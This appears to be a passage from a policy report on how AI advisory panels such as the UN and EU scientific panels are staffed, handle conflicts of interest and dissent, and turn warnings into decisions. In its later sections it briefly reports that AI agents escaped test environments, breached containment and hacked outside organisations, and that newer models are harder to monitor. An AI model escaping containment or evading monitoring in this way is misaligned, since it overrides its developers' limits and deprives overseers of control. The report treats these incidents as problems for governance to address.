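Biographies on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page show that five of the 40 members work at large companies that develop AI: Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta, Silvio Savarese at Salesforce and Andrei Neznamov at the Russian bank Sberbank. Several others founded or run smaller technology firms. None of the members works for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models led to many of this year's most important warnings. A panel can therefore be open to company researchers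 and still lack the ones it most needs to hear from.

Conflicts of interest can also involve governments, so a rule that dealt only with companies would not cover them all. When the General Assembly appointed the UN panel, Ukraine raised concerns about a possible conflict involving an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

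The OECD's group gave a company researcher more influence than an ordinary member has. In March 2025 its three co-chairs were Stuart Russell, a computer science professor; Michael Schönstein, a German official; and Francesca Rossi, who led IBM's work on AI ethics. Rossi presented the group's plan for studying AI agents, proposed a definition and chose questions for discussion. She also spoke at length about the risks of agents, including bias and over-reliance, so there is no sign that she was protecting IBM. But a co-chair from industry can shape the agenda without meaning to, and sharing the role with a professor and an official is a useful safeguard.

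The differences between the EU and UN rules make some sense given what each panel does. The UN panel summarises existing research and does not recommend policies, so a company employee on the panel has fewer chances to help or harm a particular firm, and the panel has less use for early knowledge of unpublished results. The EU panel can send a qualified alert about a named company's model. It would benefit far more from inside information, but a member employed by that company or a competitor would have a direct interest in whether to send one. The EU is right to exclude current employees and get the information in other ways.

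### Researchers and executives

A research scientist at an AI company knows how its tests went but usually has no authority to disclose the results. The chief executive can authorise disclosure, but often knows the technical details second-hand and has a duty to promote the company's interests. Executives also have less need of a seat on an expert group, because they can already get a meeting with a minister.

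In the US, executives have access to the President himself. Stanciuc (2026), in *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests*, reports that those three and Anthropic's Dario Amodei were on the guest list for a White House lunch on AI in September. Guests at a lunch don't have to declare their interests or explain which of their claims they can support with evidence.

The President also gets formal advice from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). President Trump appointed its first members on 25 March, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026). The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) describes the members as "foremost luminaries" who make recommendations on strengthening American leadership in science and technology. Executives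 can reasonably advise on that, since they know what would help their companies grow, but a council set up to promote an industry is a poor place to judge whether one of their products is dangerous.

In October, Trump created another body, the Super Intelligence Force, and put four officials in charge: the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the government's personnel director. It has no budget or statutory authority, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Its job includes coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers and public interest groups.

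No company employee leads the force, but some awkward relationships remain. The FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that escaped their test environments, and he was also present when both companies signed Trump's one-page safety accord. The four leaders can meet company executives whenever they like, but none of the four is a frontier researcher, so they will need someone who can check the executives' technical claims.

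The status of AI executives makes this harder. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that some elected officials want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another described executives who dismissed outside experts as out of date and claimed that only people who build AI understand it. If a government bars company scientists from its expert groups while ministers still socialise with company executives, it loses some technical knowledge without removing most of the commercial influence.

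The line between researchers and executives is not always clear. Savarese, for example, is both Salesforce's chief scientist and a Stanford professor. A person's responsibilities are a better guide than their job title. Someone who sets company policy, manages a product's sales or speaks for the company to governments should count as an executive, whatever their scientific record.

### Five ways to take part

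Governments do not have to choose between giving company researchers a vote and ignoring them.

| Role | Knowledge gained | Influence given | What to disclose | When to stand aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting member | Practical judgement throughout the work | High: a vote, and a hand in the agenda and drafting | Pay, shares, grants and past employers, in public | Any item on their employer or a direct competitor |
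| Non-voting member | Almost the same | Medium to high: they can still shape the discussion | The same | The same, and whenever members settle their conclusions |
| Witness | Answers to the group's questions | Low, if the group chooses the questions | Employer, shares, and whether the company approved the evidence | As soon as they have given evidence |
| Reviewer | Corrections to a draft | Low, if the writers can reject comments | Name and employer, published with the comments | Judgements about their employer or competitors, though they may correct facts |
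| Secondee | Daily hands-on help | High, and hard for outsiders to see | Who pays them, shares, and any right to return | All work on their employer or its competitors |

Members of the EU panel can have more influence through drafting than through voting. The panel needs a majority of its 60 members to issue a qualified alert, so one vote has little effect on the result. But the Commission can give a task to a rapporteur and two contributors, each of whom does a large share of the drafting. Taking away a company researcher's vote while letting them write the first draft would therefore do very little to limit their influence.

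Standing aside works well for narrow conflicts, such as a report on one company's model, but badly when the question affects the whole industry. If a panel is discussing whether governments should restrict open-weight models, every frontier developer has something to gain or lose, and a Meta researcher who stood aside from everything that affected Meta might miss most of the panel's work. This is the main practical reason not to give current employees a vote on a body that advises on regulation.

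Secondees have the most useful skills, because they can sit beside a government tester and fix an experiment. They may also see competitors' secrets and influence colleagues every day without anyone recording it. Wei and colleagues heard that some US government posts exist only if an outside organisation pays for them, and that companies can help to pay. A former congressional staffer added that technical staff sometimes make an office less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation. That may be because they understand the technology better or because they share the industry's assumptions, and the office would struggle to tell which. The government should pay secondees itself and keep them away from their own company's models.

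Company review has already worked for the International AI Safety Report, where companies could correct mistakes without controlling the conclusions. Publishing their comments, except for real secrets, would also let readers see what the companies had tried to change.

Company researchers should normally be witnesses and reviewers for most expert groups. In the EU, the chair of the Scientific Panel can already arrange a hearing with stakeholders if at least three members ask, and the Commission must publish the list of participants and the hearing's conclusions. Some evidence will be too sensitive for a public hearing, so the panel would also need private sessions, with a published note of who attended and what subject they discussed.

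A broad scientific body like the UN panel can reasonably include a few company researchers as full members if it publishes their declarations of interest and adopts a rule on when they must stand aside. It should not let them chair work on subjects in which their employers have a large stake.

The organizers of a hearing should ask several companies the same questions separately. For example, they could ask which dangerous ability each company expects its models to gain next, what result would show that a model has it, and how confident the company's researchers are. The group could compare the answers before the companies could coordinate them, then ask government testers to check the most important claims.

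## Keeping advisory bodies broad

Governments have two good reasons to want a broad advisory body. A varied group may catch what specialists miss, and people who bear the risks of AI can reasonably expect a say in how their government handles those risks. These reasons can call for different members, though officials often treat them as one.

The first report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes errors in software translating medical phrases in Tigrinya, a language spoken by seven to nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. "Antibiotics" became "insecticides", and "smallpox" became "syphilis". An engineer who reads only English test scores would never learn of these errors. A nurse who speaks Tigrinya would notice them immediately, and that knowledge qualifies the nurse for an expert group just as a virologist's knowledge does. Patients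 have a different claim. They may know nothing about the software that the nurse hasn't already reported, but they should have some influence over whether a clinic uses it because they might refuse a medicine they think is poison.

When officials add a member for their expertise, they ask what the candidate knows that the rest of the group does not, but when they want someone to represent a group of people, they also have to ask who chose the candidate to speak for that group. Sonia Livingstone, a professor on the UN panel, is an expert on children's rights online and can tell the other members what researchers have found, but no family chose her as its representative. An elected officer of a parents' association might not have read any of the research but would have a better claim to speak for families.

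Confusion starts when people expect the same panel member to give independent advice and represent a country. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that when the panel was appointed in February 2026, Iran's representative urged that the "voice of developing countries must be heard". Yet the panel's members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. Countries are supposed to speak for themselves at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting that the General Assembly created in the same resolution as the panel. The meeting lasts two days at most. If the UN's 193 member states shared two eight-hour days equally, each would get about five minutes, before any company or charity had spoken, so it is understandable that governments look to the panel for a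 voice as well.

### The EU panel's 60 seats

The European Commission must appoint to the EU's Scientific Panel at least one and at most three nationals of each of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area (the 27 EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). This requirement holds only if qualified people apply and the panel can still cover the subjects it needs. At least four-fifths of the panel's members must be nationals of those countries.

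On a panel of 60, four-fifths is 48 seats, which leaves at most 12 for members from outside the EU and EEA. If every EU and EEA country gets one seat and the Commission fills all 12 outside seats, 18 remain for second and third members from EU and EEA countries.

| Seats | Under the rule, with as many outsiders as possible | Actual members |
|---|---|---|
| First member from each EU or EEA country | 30 | 29 |
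| Further EU and EEA members | 18 | 20 |
| Other nationals | 12 | 11 |
| Total | 60 | 60 |

The right-hand column comes from counting the names on the European Commission's list. Only Liechtenstein, with about 40,000 people, has no member. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden have three each, six countries have two, and 16 have one. The members from outside these countries include two Americans, two Britons, two Canadians and one Chinese researcher.

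Guaranteeing each country a seat, whatever its size, takes up about half the panel. Germany has well over 100 times as many people as Malta but only three times as many seats. The panel could lose some expertise this way, because a fourth German might know more about testing models than the only qualified applicant from a small country. The loss is probably small, though, because the rule considers people's nationality, not where they work. Mantas Mazeika, for example, fills one of Lithuania's two seats and works at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. But for the same reason, the rule doesn't ensure that anybody on the panel knows how Lithuanian hospitals or schools use AI.

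The panel's members vary less in subject than in nationality. Most are academics, and the areas of expertise the Commission names include testing general-purpose models, cyber attacks, misuse and measuring computing power. That suits a body whose main job is to warn about such models. The regulation also mentions expertise in fundamental rights and equality. The Commission's summary leaves this out, although some members work on law and ethics.

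The whole panel will seldom work on anything together, because the Commission can give a task to just three members. If these three need confidential information from a company, a third of the panel has to support the request, and only the three may then see what the company sends. A qualified alert needs 31 votes, so at least 28 of those voters could be relying on evidence they have not seen. Some limit on access is sensible because the Commission has to protect trade secrets. But a labour economist outside the group can't notice what the three have missed unless the three describe the evidence well enough for others to question it.

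### The UN panel's 40 seats

The Secretary-General picked the UN panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants in over 140 countries. The UN counts 19 women and 21 men among them. The members come from 37 countries, the same number as on the EU panel. China, Germany and the US have two members each, and the other 34 countries have one each.

The UN panel can have at most two members of the same nationality, and at most two with the same employer or other affiliation. Negotiators tried each limit separately before adopting both. A June draft (United Nations, 2025) limited members by nationality only, which would have let one company place any number of staff of different nationalities. A July draft (United Nations, 2025) limited them by affiliation only, which would have let Americans from 40 different institutions fill the panel.

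The nationality limit restricts how many members can come from the countries where most frontier research happens. According to the panel's report, the US has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Together they can have at most four seats, or 10% of the panel. The two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are university professors, and neither works for a frontier developer.

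The picture changes if you count employers instead of passports. By the biographies that the United Nations publishes, 11 of the 40 members have a post at an American university or company:

| Member | Nationality | US university or company |
|---|---|---|
| Vipin Kumar | US | University of Minnesota |
| Martha Palmer | US | University of Colorado |
| Adji Bousso Dieng | Senegal | Princeton |
| Aleksandra Korolova | Latvia | Princeton |
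| Hoda Heidari | Iran | Carnegie Mellon |
| Alvitta Ottley | Saint Kitts and Nevis | Washington University in St. Louis |
| Maria Ressa | Philippines | Columbia |
| Silvio Savarese | Italy | Salesforce and Stanford |
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopia | Microsoft |
| Joëlle Barral | France | Google DeepMind |
| Maximilian Nickel | Germany | Meta |

The limit guarantees less variety than a list of 37 countries suggests, though it doesn't cut the panel off from American research. Of the eight members who are African nationals, four hold professorships in Europe or North America. Someone like Tegawendé Bissyandé, a professor in Luxembourg who co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso, may be ideal for spotting what others miss, because he knows both places. But he has less of a claim to speak for people in Burkina Faso who have never heard of the panel.

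About three-quarters of the members have university posts. The panel assesses how AI will affect jobs, but only one member's biography, Leslie Teo's from Singapore, mentions a career in economics, and none mentions a trade union. The biographies are only a few lines long, so they may leave out relevant experience.

The panel's breadth did not persuade its most important sceptic, the US. The General Assembly approved the list of members by 117 votes to 2, with the US and Paraguay against. The US representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported that the US also objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. The Secretary-General answered that the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's digital office had independently reviewed the candidates. Rejected applicants can learn from this who judged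 them, but not how. More openness about the scoring would have been useful, but it would probably not have changed the US vote, because the US objected to the UN doing this work at all.

### Why breadth erodes

A government can sincerely promise a broad advisory group and still end up with a narrow one. Few people know frontier AI well and are free to advise, so the same ones are chosen repeatedly. For example, Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, adds that Bengio is on the advisory board of a UK funding programme and leads a project that it funds. Kahl asks who checks how these roles fit together, but doesn't claim that any single one is improper.

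Even if every role is performed well, overlapping membership makes agreement between bodies less informative. The UN panel warns that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", the term that Bengio and colleagues use in the International AI Safety Report. The dilemma is real, but a minister who reads about it in both documents has not received two independent opinions. Averaging a group's views can't remove an error its members share, and the same applies to combining reports that have the same chair.

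The time required is another obstacle to broad membership. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* describes a seat on its panel as unpaid. In the three months before their first report, the members held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, or nearly five a week. Not every member would have had to attend them all, but a professor can count such work as part of the job and a company can lend an employee, while a nurse or the only policy officer at a small charity would have to give up paid hours or free time.

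The EU pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks the AI Office requests. Members who prepare a qualified alert on their own initiative seem to receive only expenses. This is an odd incentive for a warning system, because the most valuable alert may be about something the AI Office has not thought to ask about.

Short deadlines make these problems worse. People had just over five weeks to apply for the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and they had to apply in English. Those who already followed UN technology policy were more likely to hear about the call in time. Once appointed, the members had to finish a report for a meeting in July, and they describe it as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", which they planned to do later. The web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report* has the full text only in English and French, and a summary in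 the UN's six official languages. A health official who reads only Spanish or Arabic can therefore read the conclusions but can't check the evidence.

Security rules then limit who sees the most important evidence. British security clearance can exclude experts who moved to the country recently, as it can with AISI's recruits. The Commission also considers "security concerns" when it assigns tasks to members of the EU panel. Even if a body keeps all its members, it can still rely on the same few cleared ones for every sensitive question.

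Finally, officials under pressure ask people they know, who recommend their own contacts. An open call helps, but reviewers with 2,600 applications still need a quick way to compare them. The easiest signs to look for are prizes, famous employers and earlier committee work, which the people missing from earlier panels are the least likely to have.

### Two groups and their critics

In 2018 the European Commission appointed an expert group of 52 people, including academics, company staff and campaigners, to write ethics guidelines for AI. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, later complained that industry had dominated the group and that it had only four ethicists. He had worked on "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour. The guidelines of April 2019 described these as "critical concerns" instead.

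Metzinger still thought the guidelines were the best available anywhere, and the idea survived even though the phrase was dropped. In June 2019 the same group recommended a ban on mass scoring of individuals, and the EU's AI Act now prohibits some kinds of social scoring.

More ethicists might have helped, but I doubt their number was the main problem, because members who knew a subject and members who had an interest to defend negotiated the same text. Readers could not tell whether the group had softened a red line because the argument for it was weak or because a company disliked it.

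Canada faced similar complaints in 2025. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, set up a task force of fewer than 30 people to help write a national strategy after a 30-day "sprint", and asked its members to consult their own networks. Civil liberties groups and academics objected that a month was too short and that industry had too much influence. However, more than 11,000 people took part in a public consultation that ran at the same time.

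That is a large response, but it only partly answers the critics. Members of the public answered questions the government had chosen, while the task force could make its own proposals. People given 30 days to consult their networks also mostly reach others whose work already involves thinking about AI.

### The dispute over the UN panel's first report

The UN panel published its first report on 1 July 2026. A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised it in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They argue mainly that the panel has not shown that it is independent of companies and governments. For example, the panel did not explain how it reached its conclusions or how it manages its members' interests. Virginia Dignum, one of the five, had served on the UN advisory body that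 recommended creating the panel, so the criticism does not come from opponents of the idea.

They also criticise how the panel handled disagreement. The panel says its job is to record both scientific consensus and disagreements, but it presents its findings as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. A government would want to know whether 39 of the 40 members agreed and one did not, or 25 agreed and 15 had doubts, but the phrase could mean either.

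This complaint is largely fair. The panel lists seven areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including the effect of AI on jobs. In a passage on elections, it notes that some experts blame AI for particular incidents while others dispute this. But the panel mostly reports gaps in the evidence rather than disagreements about what existing evidence means. With three months to write, members may have found it quicker to agree on cautious wording than to set out both sides of an argument. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, finds a similar effect in the panel's definition of AI, which describes what systems do without mentioning the people who build them. Salvaggio admits that the panel elsewhere blames harm mainly on decisions about design and use.

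Tucker and colleagues also think that the panel put frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and gave less space to the harms of existing systems, priorities that matched the research interests of some of its most prominent members. They want to know how the panel ranked its topics, but they do not question those members' integrity.

The July report only partly supports this criticism. Much of it covers child safety, human rights, and the uses of AI in health and education, and the first risks in its summary are sexual abuse images, deepfakes and chatbots that harm users' mental health. Later events support the criticism more. In July the panel suggested the environment, child safety and governance as subjects for its next short papers, but the first to appear, in September, was about humans losing control of AI agents, a subject Bengio has worked on and warned about for years.

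The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may have had an innocent reason for choosing loss of control as its subject. It had said that it would respond to pressing issues as they arose, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio argues that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together in a real system. An early-warning body that ignored such an incident would be failing at its job. But a panel that followed its co-chair's interests would have chosen the same subject, so a published method for choosing topics is needed to tell the two explanations apart.

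Tucker and colleagues are less convincing about evidence. They say the panel warns against relying on developers' own assessments but then relies on evidence from developers or people close to them, such as the doubling time for the tasks that AI agents can complete. However, the doubling times match those of METR, a non-profit that tests public models. Tucker and colleagues would still be right to ask the panel to state where each number came from and who had an interest in it.

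The panel does not seem to have replied to them directly. Its co-chairs have described the report as a common baseline for all governments, according to Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. Other statements answer some of the questions. Tucker and colleagues asked whether governments could edit the panel's findings, as they do with the summary of the UN's climate reports, which they approve line by line. The UN says its officials do not review or approve the findings, and the panel says it had full discretion over the content. The staff who helped draft the report took their instructions on content from the panel.

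The panel names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but does not say how much each gave or on what conditions. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in September that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The members' declarations of interest would help readers judge how serious such ties are.

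The panel had been warned about these problems. In February, Britain's representative urged the new members to agree on how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish the rules. Oweke explains in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* why no rules existed. Developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the panel, rich countries fiercely opposed this, and the two sides settled for a vague resolution that left the panel to invent its own procedures. Oweke represented developing countries in UN talks on AI, so this is an insider's account, but from one side.

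### Which remedies work

The EU has tried to solve the problem of mixed groups by appointing two bodies, the Scientific Panel and a 174-member stakeholder group called the Advisory Forum. The forum's members come from academia, civil society and industry, including small firms, and the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cyber security have permanent places (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). This is better than the 2018 arrangement because each body has a clearer job.

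The forum's size is a weakness. If each of the 174 members spoke for two minutes, it would take almost six hours. Most of the work will have to happen in small groups or in writing, which suits organisations with paid policy staff. The forum also can't send a qualified alert. If a disability charity on the forum learns of a danger, it has to persuade someone on the Scientific Panel to take it up. The Commission could fix this at little expense by letting a set number of forum members put a question to the panel and requiring the panel to answer in writing within a month.

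A separate forum can also be narrower than the expert group. In July 2026 the UN's telecommunications agency helped convene an AI for Good Global Commission. Common Dreams reported that its co-chairs were Rwanda's president and the chief executive of Salesforce, and that early members included the head of Amazon and a co-founder of Anthropic.

Before the UN settled on its own design, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a more elaborate one in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. A committee of 15 to 20 independent experts would write the main report. Four working groups would support the committee, each with at most three members with industry ties. Companies and civil society would each have a council that met the experts at least three times a year and saw drafts early.

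Much of that is sensible, but two of the voting rules would cause trouble. A council could add a footnote to the report only if all its members agreed, so the broader the council, the less often it could do so. A body of 40 governments could change the experts' text by a two-thirds vote, and 27 governments might well agree to remove an embarrassing finding. Another proposed rule, which lets any government add a dissenting footnote, is much safer because it leaves the original text in place.

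Since 1972, the US Federal Advisory Committee Act has required advisory committees to be "fairly balanced" in their members' points of view and to hold most meetings in public. In 2020 a federal judge found that a presidential commission on policing had broken the law because its members all came from law enforcement. But "fairly balanced" is vague, some judges have doubted that courts can apply it at all, and a ruling may come after the committee has done most of its work. The law also exempts groups made up entirely of federal officials, so President Trump's Super Intelligence Force would be exempt if its four leaders were its only members.

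A government could make a rule requiring balanced committees easier to apply by publishing a short list of the knowledge a committee needs before choosing members, then showing which member supplies each item. Anyone could then see what knowledge was missing, and no court would have to define balance.

Paying members is probably the simplest improvement. If the UN paid the 40 members of its advisory body $500 a day for 50 days a year, it would cost $1 million, a tenth of the annual budget of the US government's small AI testing centre. The UN could pay only people who would otherwise lose income, since professors on full salaries might not need it. Whoever provides the money could gain influence, so Tucker and colleagues want donors to pay into a common fund that no single government controls. The present resolution only encourages voluntary contributions, including travel support for people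 from developing countries.

Rotation prevents a small group from becoming permanent, but both panels handle it badly. All 40 UN members finish on the same day, 11 February 2029, and the EU's 60 members all serve the same two-year term. When terms end together, a panel could lose most of its experienced members at once, or keep most of them and make newcomers wait years for a seat. Replacing a third of the members each year would avoid both problems. Rotation also needs a wider pool of candidates. The EU keeps a reserve list of qualified applicants who did not get a seat, and could invite some of them to help with individual tasks so that more candidates for the next panel have experience.

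The EU panel's open hearings can bring in people who would never apply for a seat. But the people who attend a hearing in Brussels are often paid by their employers to be there. Organisers could reserve half the time for witnesses with no professional lobbyist, pay their fares and provide interpreters. They should also ask witnesses what they have seen happen, since a nurse's account of a bad translation is more useful to the experts than a general opinion about AI.

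Publishing dissent takes almost no effort and would make a panel's reports considerably more accurate. For each main finding, a panel could publish how many members agreed and let those who didn't explain why in a paragraph or two, with evidence. Morse and colleagues suggest including "all credible positions", but someone would then have to decide which positions are credible. A low bar is best, such as letting any three members publish an objection. Companies will quote the dissents that suit them, and some members may object to get attention. Those risks are smaller than the risk of a false appearance of agreement, particularly in horizon scanning, where the person who disagrees may be the first to have noticed a new capability.

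None of these remedies gives ordinary people much of a say. Citizens' panels can, because organisers choose the members by lottery, pay them, let them question experts and ask for their recommendations. Belgium held one on AI in 2024, with 60 people. A lottery avoids the network problem, but it does not guarantee variety. If a group makes up 2% of the population, the chance that a random panel of 60 includes none of its members is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. Organisers usually reduce this risk with quotas for characteristics such as age, sex, region and education, although they can't set quotas for every group at once.

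Citizens' panels are well suited to judging how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it, which experts have no special authority to decide. They are poorly suited to judging whether a test result is alarming, because they are slow and their members start with little technical knowledge. In the UK government's small study for its 2023 scenarios, members of the public put safety above capability. A government could hold a panel every year or two on a question about risk, such as how sure officials should be of a danger before they delay a useful model. Officials would then have an answer ready when a warning arrived, instead of having to guess at public opinion in a hurry.

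## From a warning to a decision

A citizens' panel can tell officials how much risk the public will accept, but someone still has to decide what to do about a particular warning. Jon Day's 2012 review of the UK's horizon scanning found that often no one makes that decision.

### Why sound warnings go unused

Sometimes nobody is responsible for acting on a warning. A scanning team can send its report to forty people, each of whom reasonably assumes that someone better placed will deal with it. AI makes this more likely because one capability can concern several departments. If a model can find flaws in hospital software, the health department, the cyber security agency and the department that deals with AI companies could each wait for the others. It helps to name one official who must accept the warning, reject it or ask for more evidence by a fixed date.

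That official also needs a threshold, agreed beforehand, for how much evidence justifies which response. Without one, officials end up arguing about the standard of proof and the evidence at the same time, often with people who would lose money or time if the government acted. CISA, the US cyber security agency, had this kind of problem when it got access to Claude Mythos Preview without clear guidance on using it.

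Warnings also compete with a department's other priorities. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes fierce competition inside the Pentagon for money and leaders' attention. It also quotes a January strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth treats moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intended. An official who wanted to delay a model because of a warning would have to argue against that policy as well as compete for funds.

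Finally, people pay less attention to warnings after false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that US tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. In a 2015 experiment, the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked volunteers to decide whether to salt roads before a possible frost. The volunteers made better decisions when the forecast included a probability, but slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no clear difference. Weather warnings are far more common than AI warnings, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that scanners should give a probability rather than just say "this could be serious".

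### A rule for acting on weak evidence

With a number, officials can use a simple rule, which weather forecasters know as the cost-loss model. They should act if

*p* × *L* × *s* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of the harm, *L* is the loss if it happens, *s* is the share of that loss the measure would avert, and *C* is the measure's cost.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that an AI-enabled attack will cause £10 billion of damage, and a measure would avert a fifth of that damage. The expected saving is 0.05 × £10 billion × 0.2, or £100 million, so the government can justify spending up to that amount. If officials receive many warnings with the same 5% probability, about 19 in 20 will prove false.

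That is hard to defend in public, even when the decisions are right. If each measure costs £40 million and the government acts on 20 separate warnings, it spends £800 million and can expect to avert £2 billion of damage. But the chance that all 20 warnings prove false is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A minister could follow the rule perfectly, spend £800 million and avert no damage. Unless the minister published the 5% estimate at the time, critics will probably call every warning a mistake.

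Rearranging the rule gives the lowest probability at which a measure is worthwhile, *C* / (*L* × *s*). For the £40 million measure it is 2%, so experts who disagree about whether the risk is 4% or 30% can still agree to act.

The rule needs a figure for the loss, and officials may disagree about how to value deaths or lost privacy in pounds. It also ignores who pays and who benefits. A measure's cost should include side effects, such as delaying a useful model or making companies less willing to share bad news. If several measures pass the test but the budget covers only one, officials should compare how much loss each averts per pound.

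The rule works worst for extreme catastrophes. If the loss is large enough, even a tiny and poorly supported probability seems to justify any expense. Averaging good and bad outcomes is also less reassuring when a country would not survive the bad ones to benefit from the good. For such risks, officials might reasonably spend more on a measure they trust than the rule allows, but they should demand better evidence that it would work.

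A more practical weakness is that the rule assumes officials must either act now or not act at all. Often they can first spend a little on finding out whether the danger is real. Suppose a £2 million test would settle the question in the example above. The table compares the expected net benefit of acting at once with that of testing first and acting only if the danger is real.

| Cost of the measure | Act now | Test first, delay does no harm | Test first, delay halves the share averted |
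|---|---|---|---|
| £40 million | £60 million | £96 million | £46 million |
| £150 million | −£50 million | £90.5 million | £40.5 million |

At a probability of 5%, the £150 million measure is not worth its cost on the warning alone, but it becomes worth considering if the government tests first. Testing is worthwhile even if the delay halves the measure's benefit. For the £40 million measure, whether to test first depends on how much benefit the delay would lose, and a government that would lose half should act now. Real tests are seldom this conclusive, so these figures overstate the value of testing.

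The main argument for graded steps is that they limit the loss if a warning proves false. Officials can start by asking the company for information, then repeat the test, then ask for extra safeguards, and restrict the model only if the evidence gets stronger. Each step should have an expiry date, so that someone has to make the case for continuing it. If a measure costs £100 million spread evenly over a year and officials learn after one month that the warning was false, ending the measure then limits the cost to about £8 million.

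In June 2026, the US government's export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models from every customer for more than two weeks. A narrower order might have let most customers keep using Fable 5 while officials investigated.

Small steps are a poor choice when the harm would be quick and permanent. If a developer is about to publish a dangerous open-weight model, officials have to act before the release.

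### The EU's qualified alert, step by step

The EU has a formal route from a scientist's concern to an official decision. Under the AI Act, the Scientific Panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the Act's most closely supervised class. The European Commission set out the procedure in a 2025 regulation.

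| Step | Who acts | What it requires | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather evidence | Panel members | They can start on their own initiative | None |
| Ask for company documents | The rapporteur for the task | Support from 20 of the 60 members, and the AI Office's agreement | AI Office processes it in two weeks |
| Send an alert | The panel | Votes from 31 of the 60 members | None |
| Assess the alert | AI Office | A complete, reasoned alert | Two weeks |
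| Respond or close | AI Office | It must inform the AI Board, made up of member states' representatives, before taking measures | Part of the same two weeks |

Any members of the panel can begin preparing an alert, but only a rapporteur can request company information, and members do not appoint their own rapporteur. A group that starts work independently may therefore need official help before it can see the best evidence. The rapporteur must also explain why the task is impossible without the information and request no more than is needed, which is hard when the panel doesn't yet know what the company has.

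The panel has 60 members, so a third is 20 votes and a simple majority is 31. This must be a majority of all members, including those who do not vote. If 15 members are away or do not answer, the alert needs 31 votes from the other 45, or 69% of them. The panel's own procedures can include a "silence procedure", in which members who do not object count as agreeing, and this would make a majority easier to reach.

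Once the alert arrives, the AI Office has two weeks to process it. At any time before it decides, the Office can ask the panel for more information, and the alert does not count as complete until the panel supplies that information. The Office's possible responses, from mildest to strongest, are to demand documents, evaluate the model, or move towards asking the company to reduce the risk or restrict the model. If the Office takes any of these measures, three panel members advise the Commission on them.

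The AI Office can also close the alert without acting on it. The regulation requires it to give reasons when it refuses a request for information, but not when it closes an alert. This is a strange omission, because refusing to act on the panel's most serious warning needs more explanation than refusing a request for information. A short written reason would also help the panel learn what evidence the AI Office finds convincing.

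The deadlines are short for government but long for AI. If the panel needs documents, the AI Office's two processing periods can take four weeks, even if the office never pauses them. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it. If these rules had applied then, and someone had told the panel on the first day, an AI Office that used all four weeks would have left only two for the company to answer, the rapporteur to write the alert and 31 people to vote for it.

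Two weeks may be too short for the AI Office's own staff, though. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the office's evaluation unit at 36 people, and several of them would presumably have to put aside other work to assess a complicated alert.

### What followed the meeting of 9 October

The panel's first known chance to use this procedure came after the summer's incidents, in which AI agents escaped test environments and hacked outside organisations. On 9 October 2026 it held the special meeting with the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, on loss of control, monitoring and self-improving AI.

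Panel members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the breach had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor, a subject of the special meeting.

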